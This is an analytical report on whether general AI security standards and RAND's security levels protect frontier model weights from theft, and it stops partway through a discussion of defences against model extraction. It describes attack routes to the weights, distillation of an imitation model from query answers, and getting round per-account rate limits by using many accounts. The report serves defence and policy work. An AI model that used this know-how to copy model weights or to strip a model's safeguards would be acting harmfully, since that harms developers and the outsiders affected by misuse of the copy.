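# Do general AI cybersecurity standards protect frontier model weights?

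## Model weights, the ways they are stolen, and how attackers are graded

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of an architecture (a fairly compact description of how its parts connect) and a very large set of weights, which the developer stores in ordinary computer files. Anyone with those files and enough suitable hardware can run the model. Companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, often called frontier developers, commonly keep the weights of their best models closed. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, while the files stay in the developer's data centres.

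Five documents set out general security or governance practice for AI. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27090. The UK government issued a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the European standards body ETSI developed into a European standard, EN 304 223. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. The documents are meant even for organizations that make limited use of AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, and a frontier developer could adopt all five. Judging whether it could then stop a capable attacker from copying its weights requires a way to describe attackers as well as defences.

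### What a thief gains

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States. The study concentrates on weights because they hold the result of every expensive step in making a model: the computing, the data and the improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). These are 2024 prices, but the large gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one matters more than the exact figures.

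A developer cannot recall model weights once someone has copied them. The original file stays where it was, so the developer may not notice the loss, and anyone with a copy can make more. A developer that runs its model as an online service can block a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, but none of these steps affects a copy on someone else's machines. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

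The theft of a closed frontier model's weights can harm people outside the company that developed it, whereas most stolen trade secrets hurt mainly their owner. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, noted that whoever steals the weights can remove the developer's safety training, and that the developer then has no say in who uses the model or for what. If the model can help someone break into computer networks or design a pathogen, the victims may never have dealt with the developer, and they had no part in deciding how much it spent on security. RAND leaves out models whose weights the developer has already published, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

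### Copying, imitating and tampering

Writers of standards often use "model theft" or "model security" for three things that call for different defences.

Weight theft means copying the weight files, whether by hacking in, going through an employee or physically reaching the machines. The defender's best advantage is the size of the files. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so moving them out takes time and shows up in network traffic. But attackers may not need the full files. A model still performs decently when each weight is stored in only four bits, and part of a model (RAND's example is 25 percent) might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the actual one.

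Model extraction means building an imitation of a model from its answers to queries, without obtaining the files. RAND distinguishes two techniques. In what it calls extraction proper, the attacker calculates the values of the weights from many responses. In distillation, the attacker trains a new model on the responses until it behaves like the original. Researchers with ordinary paid access have recovered one component, the embedding matrix, of several OpenAI models. It is unclear how far the method could go, and the opinions of the experts RAND consulted ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Defenders limit the number of queries per customer, watch for suspicious patterns and add a little noise to outputs. These measures do not protect the files themselves, which a developer could still leave on a researcher's laptop.

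Theft is an attack on confidentiality, whereas tampering is an attack on integrity, in which the attacker alters the weights or poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves. Thiergart treats such sabotage as a separate threat that grows when rival countries are nearly level in AI. RAND mostly leaves it out, except where an attacker manipulates a model as a step towards stealing it. The standard defence is to compare a file's digital fingerprint with a trusted record. This reveals any change to the file but not theft, because copying a file doesn't change its fingerprint. Some measures protect against both tampering and theft, such as regularly comparing the software around the weights with a clean reference version. But a developer cannot assume that having many protections against poisoned data and manipulated models does much to keep the weights secret.

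### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from frontier AI companies, and combined their views with published evidence. It listed an attack vector if someone had demonstrably used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them reported uses that are not public. The list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories.

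| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting unpatched software; finding "zero-days", flaws unknown to the vendor |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into giving up passwords; using exposed keys |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Breaking its encryption; planting a backdoor in it |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy |
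| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software; extraction; distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching machines with no network connection; reading electromagnetic emissions |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a device; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Corrupting code or equipment that the developer buys in |
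| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; placing a job candidate |

Only five of the 38 routes to the weights that RAND lists are specific to AI. RAND left out data poisoning because it is seldom part of a theft, and for the same reason included prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a model's input) only when it leads to running code. A security document that covered only AI-specific attacks would miss most of the routes, unless it also incorporated ordinary security practice from other sources.

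Strong defences against one category of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. If a developer hardens its software against every known exploit but a researcher keeps an old training checkpoint on a weaker server, the attacker will target that server. Similarly, a strong network defence does not protect the weights from a system administrator who takes a bribe.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

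A hobbyist and an intelligence agency may try the same routes, but their chances of success are very different. RAND therefore grades attackers into five levels of operational capacity (OC), defined by the resources behind a single operation rather than by the attacker's identity. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study on protecting research know-how, kept the same five definitions.

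| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or, for an insider, far fewer resources but real access |
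| OC4, standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

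OC4 and OC5 operations differ largely in how much priority the attacker gives them. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones, so the same government may fall in either category depending on how badly it wants a particular model.

Each class has a matching security level. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs, SL2 most professional opportunists, SL3 crime syndicates or insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading institutions. SL5 is defined more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. To decide which measures each level needs, experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. A measure against a given vector then went into the lowest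 level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector. In the study's text, RAND counts eight vectors that are likely feasible only for OC4 or OC5, while a summary figure shows about a dozen that are beyond non-state attackers.

RAND's scale groups insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, with ransomware gangs, though they have little in common, because defending against either costs roughly the same. As a result, SL2, which consists mostly of good current industry practice, does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

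### Who can read the weights, from SL1 to SL5

The levels are cumulative, and the limits on access to the weights show how much changes on the way up.

At SL1 the developer gives only relevant groups of employees access to the weights, and logs which account used them and when. At SL2 the developer may no longer store the weights on laptops, only on servers. The full development team can still have access, but each member needs a physical security key and must work from the internal network or through an encrypted connection to it, and the developer records their access in a log that nobody can edit. The security team also blocks stray copies or regularly searches the network for them.

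At SL3, authorized staff can no longer simply open the weights file, because anyone who can read it can copy it. RAND offers several alternatives. Staff may use vetted functions, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer. They may run any code on a server whose total output stays very small, for example under 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. Or they may work freely with the weights on an isolated machine, in a room that no storage device enters or leaves. RAND also limits how many people have access: at most 100 can use the output-limited server, 50 can use the isolated machines and 20 can make copies. No outside service may reach the weights. RAND concedes that many existing workflows fail these conditions because they give full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings.

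At SL4, hardware rather than software limits how much data can leave. The weights sit in physically separate installations, and components such as low-bandwidth cables cap the outflow across all connections, for example at 5 percent of the weights' size per year. Requests pass through specialised chips that cannot run arbitrary code. Even two people acting together cannot physically reach the machines without further approval, and those with direct access go through a reliability programme modelled on the one for American nuclear weapons personnel.

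At SL5, nobody works with the system alone. The weights stay either on a completely isolated network or inside tamper-proof devices that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and judged SL5 unattainable. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, and a separate SL5 Standard appeared in 2026.

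An auditor who only had to check that a developer "controls access to its models" could pass all of these arrangements, from the logged file share to the sealed device.

### How firm the scale is

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes its sets of measures as "preliminary benchmark security systems" and adds that companies should not use the levels as a standard. The levels are a tool for relating effort to likely results. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. Above that, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought SL3 would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

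Some of the sample figures are also loose. For the output-limited server at SL3, RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. That gives a single researcher 12 gigabytes a year, more than 1 percent of a one-terabyte model. The principle still holds, but anyone turning the benchmarks into binding requirements would have to recalculate the figures. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still called their own adaptation of the levels a preliminary framework.

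Estimates of where frontier developers stand are rougher still. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force working towards SL5, guessed in her talk dated 30 May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much lower. She presented this as her own estimate because the companies do not publish such information. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack essay from about May 2026, puts the companies at "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with some measures from SL4. The essay cites Anthropic, which reported that it lets only approved programs run and limits outgoing bandwidth at the network level. SL4 would require the bandwidth limit to be in hardware.

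Neither estimate rests on an outside inspection, and the companies' own statements do little to confirm either. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post comparing those statements, reports that Google DeepMind claimed SL2, xAI claimed to be safe from a "motivated non-state actor" (which the post calls very implausible), and OpenAI did not specify which attackers it could withstand. The 2026 essay also recounts how an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April of that year through access the company had given a contractor. The group apparently gained use of the model and not its weights, so the episode is weak evidence about weight security, but it gives some reason to doubt a confident SL3 rating. If SL3 is about right, the leading developers can probably hold off criminals and most insiders but cannot count on holding off a state.

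### Kinds of document, and what "shall" commits anyone to

Security standards have long differed in how much they prescribe, and RAND's benchmarks are near the prescriptive end. General frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. The best-known example is the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Narrower standards, such as those for cryptographic modules, tend to be more prescriptive. Flexibility suits a company that is the one harmed by its own mistakes. It works less well when the harm falls on others, because two companies can follow the same framework in good faith and reach very different ideas of what robust security means. However, prescriptive standards can lead people to work through the list instead of examining their system.

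The five general documents take four forms:

- A management system standard (ISO/IEC 42001) covers how an organisation sets policy, assesses its risks, chooses measures and reviews the results. The choice of measures stays largely with the organisation.
- Guidance (ISO/IEC 27090) consists of explanation and advice.
- A baseline (the UK Code and EN 304 223) is a set of minimum provisions for every organisation in scope, whoever its attackers may be.
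- A control matrix (the AI Controls Matrix) is a structured catalogue of controls, each a single measure or objective that an organisation carries out and an auditor can check.

How strictly these standards bind an organisation depends partly on whether their provisions say "shall" or "should". In the drafting conventions of ISO, IEC and ETSI, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation, which it can depart from and still conform. A requirement can still be vague. "The organisation shall determine appropriate access controls" is compulsory but leaves the strength of those controls open, whereas "The organisation should keep weights on isolated hardware" would be far more specific but optional. It also matters whether anyone outside the organisation checks that it conforms. The procedure by which someone attests that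 an organisation has met a standard is called conformity assessment.

Five questions follow for each document.

1. Does it name model weights as an asset? An organisation may file them under "models", "data" or "intellectual property", and may then protect them no better than anything else in that class.
2. Does it require their confidentiality? Provisions against tampering or extraction do not count, and neither does a "should".
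3. Does it name an attacker? Without one, a developer that plans for OC2 and a developer that plans for OC4 can both claim to have done enough.
4. Does it have levels, so that protection can rise with what a thief could do with the model?
5. Can an outsider check that a developer meets it, and would the check test whether the defences hold or only whether the paperwork exists?

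## ISO/IEC 42001: a management system for AI

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use products built on AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reprints the international text unchanged. Several large AI companies hold a certificate under the standard, so it matters whether an auditor has to look at the weights before granting one.

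### From scope to certificate

An organisation first decides what its management system will cover. It has to consider its role (developer, provider, customer and so on), the laws and contracts that bind it, and the requirements of interested parties. It must then put the scope in writing. Top management adopts an AI policy, which must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and makes someone responsible for keeping the system in line with the standard.

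The organisation then sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It identifies the risks that affect its AI objectives, estimates their consequences and, where applicable, their "realistic likelihood", and ranks them for treatment. It must design the process so that repeated assessments can give consistent, valid and comparable results.

The organisation must separately assess how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals and societies, and must consider the findings in its risk assessment. This is probably the part of the standard most relevant to weight theft, because most of the harm from a stolen frontier model would fall on outsiders. A developer that counted only its own commercial loss would not conform. It is less clear whether theft counts as "foreseeable misuse". A developer can easily foresee that a thief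 would misuse the model, but it could read the clause as covering only its own customers.

To treat the risks, the organisation chooses how to deal with each one, works out which controls it needs, and compares them with the reference list in Annex A to make sure it has not missed a necessary one. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The organisation may leave out an Annex A control that it finds unnecessary in its risk assessment, provided no outside rule requires it, and may add controls of its own. Google Cloud tells customers in *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

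After that, the organisation runs the controls, monitors whether they work, audits itself at planned intervals and corrects what it finds. Certification is optional. If the organisation wants a certificate, an outside body examines the system in two stages, broadly the documents first and then the practice. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), an online guide to the audit, describes a three-year cycle with a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and recertification in the third. Amazon Web Services, for example, announced its certificate in November 2024 and reported a first surveillance audit with no findings a year later.

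### What Annex A could do for the weights

The 38 controls in Annex A (the match with RAND's 38 attack vectors is a coincidence) fall into nine groups.

| Group | Controls | Nearest point of contact with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | The AI policy may cover AI resources and assets |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Defined roles, which may include security; a channel for raising concerns |
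| Resources | 5 | An inventory of data, tools, computing and staff |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Consequences for individuals and societies |
| Life cycle | 9 | Conditions for deployment; monitoring; event logs |
| Data | 5 | Quality and origin of the data, not secrecy of the trained model |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | A plan for telling users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Little; these concern responsible and intended use |
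| Third parties and customers | 3 | Division of responsibilities; checks on suppliers |

The resource controls come closest to protecting weights. An organisation that adopts them documents the tools behind its AI systems, and the guidance in Annex B lists "models" and algorithms as examples. The organisation also documents its computing resources, including storage. A developer that did this thoroughly would have a list of every place where it keeps weights, which would help it find old training checkpoints left on less secure servers. But these controls only require documentation and do not restrict who may open the files.

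The life-cycle controls protect weights less than they appear to. One requires the organisation to ensure that a system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment, but someone can steal the weights long before then, during training. Another requires it to enable event logs at least while the system is in use. A log of customers' queries would satisfy that wording without recording who read the weight files.

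The supplier control could apply to a cloud company that hosts the weights or a contractor with access to them. It requires the organisation to have a process for ensuring that what suppliers provide fits its own approach to responsible development. If that approach includes strict rules on weights, the rules should extend to suppliers, but the control doesn't itself require such rules.

Neither the requirement clauses nor any of the 38 controls mentions model weights or theft. Most of the controls, 25 of them, require the organisation to document something. Annex B could give more detail, including on attacks, but any mention of model theft there would carry little force, because organisations do not have to justify ignoring the guidance. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), includes security as a heading in Annex C, as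 one of eleven objectives that an organisation might choose to pursue.

### Leaving security to ISO/IEC 27001

This thin coverage is partly deliberate. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, organisations should concentrate on features that are unique to AI and fit the new system into their existing management. For information security, the existing system is usually built on ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security management. The two standards share a structure so that a company can run them together. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* shows that Annex D has a section on such integration. iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, a distributor's summary, gives ISO/IEC 27001 as an example of a standard to combine with ISO/IEC 42001.

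The division of labour makes sense for a bank with a chatbot, but it leaves most of the problem of weight theft outside ISO/IEC 42001, because only five of the 38 routes to the weights that RAND identifies are specific to AI. A company can also obtain the AI certificate without the security one, because ISO/IEC 42001's only normative reference (a document whose content an organisation needs in order to conform) is a standard on AI terminology.

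A company can meet both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 without reaching any particular level of protection. Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 leaves an organisation to assess its own risks and justify its choice of controls in a statement of applicability. Its reference list includes far more ordinary security measures, such as access control, so a developer that applied it to the weights would have many more relevant controls to choose from. The developer would still decide how strong to make those measures and which attackers they should stop.

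### A worked example

Suppose a developer includes weight theft in its risk assessment. It scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and treats any risk that scores 12 or more. It gives theft by a criminal gang a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 5, for a score of 15. Theft by a foreign intelligence service gets the same consequence but a likelihood of only 2, because the developer has never noticed such an attempt. The score is 10, so the developer accepts the risk.

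To treat the criminal risk, the developer keeps weights off laptops, issues physical security keys and records access in a log that nobody can edit. It lists these measures in its statement of applicability as its own controls, alongside the Annex A controls on resources, event logs and suppliers. It then lowers its likelihood rating for criminal theft to 2, which reduces the risk score to 10, and the head of security accepts the remaining risk.

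| Step | The auditor can object if | The developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer ignored legal duties or the needs of interested parties | Which products, sites and stages of development to include |
| Risk criteria | There are none, or they cannot separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | The scales and the threshold of 12 |
| Risk assessment | It omits harm to society, or the same risk gets a new score each year for no reason | The likelihoods of 3 and 2 |
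| Treatment | The developer never compared its controls with Annex A, or left exclusions unexplained | Which controls to adopt and how strong to make them |
| Remaining risk | No manager with authority approved it | Whether a score of 10 is acceptable |
| Operation | Weights turn up on a laptop, or nobody checks whether the controls work | What to measure and how often |

The developer has to act on the objections in the last row. For example, if the plan prohibits storing weights on laptops and the auditor finds them on one, the developer has to correct the failure, look for its cause and check whether the same thing has happened elsewhere.

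The auditor has much less basis for judging the likelihood scores. The measures in the example roughly match RAND's SL2, which should stop most lone professionals but not a crime syndicate, so the developer has probably overrated the measures. The 2 for a foreign intelligence service looks even less accurate, since a capable service might well leave no trace. The standard's wording would support an auditor determined to argue that such scores are not "realistic" or that the results are not "valid". But the standard doesn't describe attackers or set a benchmark for what stops them, so the auditor would have only their own judgement to set against the developer's. A second developer might give the intelligence service a 4 and spend heavily on hardware that limits how much data can leave the building, yet both developers could earn the same certificate.

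### Who holds the certificate, and for what

The frontier developer Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited certification body, had issued its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The announcement refers to the company's "AI management system" without listing products or sites. An Anthropic help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work also mentions the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for it dated 21 October 2025.

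*Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced Google's certificate on 18 December 2024. Google Cloud says the certificate covers its cloud platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as in scope, and a separate Microsoft announcement adds Security Copilot and the models Microsoft offers through Azure AI Foundry, including OpenAI's.

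OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July 2026, shows which products fall under ISO/IEC 27001 and several other audit programmes, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's models can thus be part of Microsoft's certified service even though OpenAI reports no such certificate. A certificate does not carry over from one company to another, and AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* states that customers do not become certified by association.

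Most of these scopes are lists of products. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, by the audit firm Sensiba, offers sample wording based on a company's role as a provider of AI services or products. Such a scope suits customers who want to know whether a chatbot comes from a well-run organisation. But outsiders learn little from it about the research cluster where a new model is training, which may hold the company's most valuable weights.

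IBM obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the management system behind its Granite language models, whose weights anyone may download. The certificate therefore cannot imply that a developer keeps its weights secret. Some buyers already seem to read it in roughly this way. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (Quintino, Moura and Calegário, 2026) proposes a scoring scheme for choosing language models in which a provider's certificate counts towards "operational maturity". The scheme scores cybersecurity separately, on such things as resistance to prompt injection.

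### Promises made elsewhere

Developers make their promises about weight theft in other documents, mainly their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Security against model theft falls under containment measures, which are one part of risk treatment. The median score for risk treatment was 21 percent. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent. Many commitments contained qualifiers such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and some had weakened between versions without a clear justification. The scores measure written policies, and actual practice may be better or worse.

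Some company statements, though vague, indicate an attacker, which the certificate does not. An outsider could therefore show, in principle, that Google DeepMind's claim to SL2 or xAI's claim to withstand a "motivated non-state actor" is false. OpenAI's statement is much harder to test because it does not specify an attacker.

Schellman certified Anthropic's management system. Anthropic does not claim that Schellman tested its defences against theft or measured it against the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Nothing in the announcement shows that an outside auditor has checked the promises about weights, but a reader could conclude this from Anthropic's wording. The announcement presents the certificate as building on existing work that includes the policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes such certifications as independent validation of "our risk frameworks".

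The separation doesn't show that the certified companies ignore weight theft in their management systems. Anthropic may well rank it near the top of its risk assessment and have controls far stronger than any in Annex A. The standard requires organisations to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and a developer has a decent reason not to publish details of its defences. OpenAI's lack of a certificate is hardly evidence that its weights are less secure.

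### The case for the standard

ISO/IEC 42001 is quite useful to a developer that already wants to protect its weights. The standard requires the developer to put someone in charge, record what it decided and why, and audit itself. Managers must also approve the remaining risk, which makes it harder to claim after a theft that nobody had considered the possibility.

The safety frameworks are weakest in these respects. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The frameworks make commitments about dangerous capabilities and theft but include few mechanisms for checking them. ISO/IEC 42001 provides such mechanisms but leaves the organisation to set its own commitments, so in principle the two could complement each other.

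ISO/IEC 42001 already lets an organisation take controls from existing sources, so a developer could write RAND's SL3 measures into its treatment plan and have an auditor check that it carries them out. Outside rules can also apply through the organisation's commitment to meet applicable requirements. California's SB-53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a framework contained a precise promise about weights, an auditor could reasonably argue that the management system must deliver it.

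However, audits take up security staff's time, which seems a minor problem for a company that spends billions on computing. A certificate may also reassure customers and officials enough that they stop asking harder questions. This is more serious, because companies describe what the certificate validates so loosely.

### The five questions

1. **Does it name model weights as an asset?** No. "Models" appear only as an example in guidance, and the developer has to decide for itself that the weights are a resource worth protecting.
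2. **Does it require their confidentiality?** No. The requirement clauses do contain a duty to protect information from loss of confidentiality, but it applies to the management system's own documents. A developer must protect the risk assessment that discusses weight theft, while protection for the weights depends on what that assessment concludes.
3. **Does it name an attacker?** No. The headings for possible risk sources in Annex C include complex environments, the level of automation, hardware problems and immature technology. None of them is a person trying to steal something.
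4. **Does it have levels?** No. An organisation should match its controls to its risks, so protection can rise with a model's capabilities, but only on a scale that the organisation draws up.
5. **Can an outsider check it?** Yes, and a well-established system of accredited auditors exists to do so. They look at practice as well as paperwork, but they check the organisation against its own plan, and only by sampling. EY CertifyPoint is frank about the limits on a certificate it issued to Google under ISO 9001, the equivalent standard for quality management: because assessors work from samples, the certificate offers no assurance about how well Google performs.

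## ISO/IEC 27090: guidance on attacks against AI systems

ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO and IEC published on 14 October 2026, is almost entirely about attacks on AI systems, a subject ISO/IEC 42001 barely covers. It describes at least a dozen kinds of deliberate attack, including theft of the model, so a developer could use it to choose the security controls that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open. How much it helps protect weights depends on how it defines model theft.

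### Scope and status

The Serbian standards institute gives the official scope in its catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). The standard covers security threats and compromises "specific to artificial intelligence (AI) systems". It aims to help organisations understand the consequences of these threats throughout a system's life cycle and describes how to detect and mitigate them. The same guidance applies to organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI, from a bank with a chatbot to a frontier developer.

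The scope of ISO/IEC 27090 contains no requirements, so an organisation can follow only part of the advice without breaking a rule. A measure becomes binding only if something else requires it, such as a customer's contract or the developer's own ISO/IEC 42001 treatment plan.

The drafting took four years. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on the published standard by a company that runs a website about ISO's security standards, dates the start to 2022. According to Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 27090*, voting and comments on the committee draft closed on 21 March 2024. A fuller 46-page draft, listed for sale in DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025-04* (2025), followed in April 2025, and the final draft came early in 2026.

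ANSI's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025* (2025) shows that the April 2025 draft offered guidance on "security threats and failures" in AI systems generally. An earlier version of IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* records that by September 2025 the committee had limited the scope to threats specific to AI. The narrower scope makes the standard less likely to cover someone copying a weights file with a stolen password, because that method works on any file.

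The committee also dropped "Guidance for" from the title. The words still appeared in March 2026, in ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090*, but not in the June edition listed in DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026). Despite the new title, the document's stated scope is still only to provide information, not to set requirements, and ISO's abstract, which IsecT quotes, still describes the content as guidance.

### How the standard is built

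IsecT lists three main clauses and three annexes.

| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| Clause 5 | Application of information security |
| Clause 6 | Types of potential compromise to AI systems |
| Clause 7 | Mitigations, and how they interact with threats and with each other |
| Annex A | Which attacks affect which stages of the life cycle and which assets |
| Annex B | AI-specific versions of conventional attacks |
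| Annex C | Federated machine learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data |

Annex A's table of attacks by stage and asset could be quite useful for protecting weights. The life-cycle controls in ISO/IEC 42001 cover development as well as use, but none mentions theft. A developer that went through the table would at least have to ask who can reach the weights during training.

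The standard spends about a page on each attack, covering how it works, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. The attacks include model stealing, poisoning (corrupting the training data or the model), evasion (inputs designed to mislead the model), prompt injection, and attempts to work out what was in the training data. IsecT's *AI security standard at FDIS* (2026) counts more than 100 references in the standard. A page is enough to name the main defences against model stealing, but hardly enough to specify how strong they should be against different attackers.

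### What "model stealing" covers

IsecT describes model stealing as theft of the valuable intellectual property in a trained system, "such as the model itself plus its training data and inputs/prompts". This definition specifies what is stolen but not how, so it covers both copying the weight files and building an imitation from the model's answers. ISO is no more specific in its abstract, where it lists "model theft" alongside data poisoning and adds that established cybersecurity practices remain essential.

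Other evidence suggests that the page on model stealing is mainly about extraction through queries. The standard's scope is limited to AI-specific threats, which include extraction but not ordinary file copying. AI security practitioners also often use "model stealing" in this narrower sense. *2. Input threats*, part of the free AI Exchange guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, gives "model stealing attack" as another name for copying a model through its inputs and outputs. The standard also has a separate annex for conventional attacks, where break-ins would naturally belong. ISO/IEC 27090 most likely covers both kinds of theft, with extraction in the main text and file copying in Annex B or under ordinary information security. This is an inference from the standard's scope and structure, and IsecT's broad definition leaves open the possibility that the page deals with both.

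The AI Exchange is the best free guide to the thinking behind the standard. OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* claims that the project contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090. The April 2025 draft was only 46 pages, so the committee probably condensed or dropped much of this material. The Exchange therefore shows material the drafters had available, but the standard's advice may differ.

OWASP sorts threats by where the attack takes place, so an OWASP text that served as input to the standard mentions model theft in three places. An attacker can use the model to build an imitation of it, break into the live system and take the weights, or take them from the development environment. OWASP calls the first of these "model exfiltration", which is confusing because security staff also use "exfiltration" for moving stolen files out of a network.

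### Building an imitation from answers

OWASP's model exfiltration corresponds to what RAND calls distillation. Suppose the target model turns an input *x* into an output *f(x)*. The attacker collects a large number of pairs, *(x₁, f(x₁))* to *(xₙ, f(xₙ))*, and uses them as training data for a second model, *g*. Training adjusts the weights of *g* until its outputs are as close as possible to the recorded ones:

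minimise (1/*n*) × Σ *L*(*g(xᵢ)*, *f(xᵢ)*)

Here *L* measures how far apart two outputs are. The calculation does not use the weights of *f*, and *g* can have a different architecture or be much smaller. The attacker hopes that *g* will also behave like *f* on inputs outside the collection. That is more likely if the collection covers a wide range of inputs, so attackers may try to cover the range methodically.

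OWASP notes that an attacker can collect input-output pairs from stored logs or by intercepting other people's inputs and outputs, as well as by querying the model. Limiting queries does not stop an attacker from taking pairs from poorly protected logs.

OWASP lists three consequences of these attacks. A competitor can take intellectual property, an attacker can practise on the imitation without the original's safeguards, and someone can produce a version without protections against harmful content. For the third, it cites Anthropic's February 2026 claim that competitors could use such attacks to create models able to produce harmful content. This is plausible, because whoever trains the imitation can keep the useful answers and discard the refusals. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from imitating its models, but that doesn't make the claim wrong. Even if such an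 attack succeeded completely, the competitor would have an imitation of Claude, and Anthropic's weight files would still be secret.

### Defences at the point of use

**Rate limits** restrict how many queries a customer can make in a given period. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions. At one per minute, it takes about a week, which gives the developer time to notice. But an attacker with 100 accounts, each with its own limit, could finish in 100 minutes. OWASP therefore also suggests a cap on total use across all accounts. This works better for a small service than a popular one. A popular service needs a cap high enough for all its legitimate customers, so an attacker's queries may not push total use over it.

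**Output restrictions** reduce what an attacker learns from each answer. If an image classifier returns "cat, 70 percent; fox, 25 percent; dog, 5 percent", an imitator can see how the model weighs the alternatives. With only "cat", the imitator learns much less and needs more queries. OWASP recommends hiding confidence figures as a defence against query-based attacks in general. This protects a chatbot less, because the attacker wants to copy the text itself, which the chatbot has to show paying customers.

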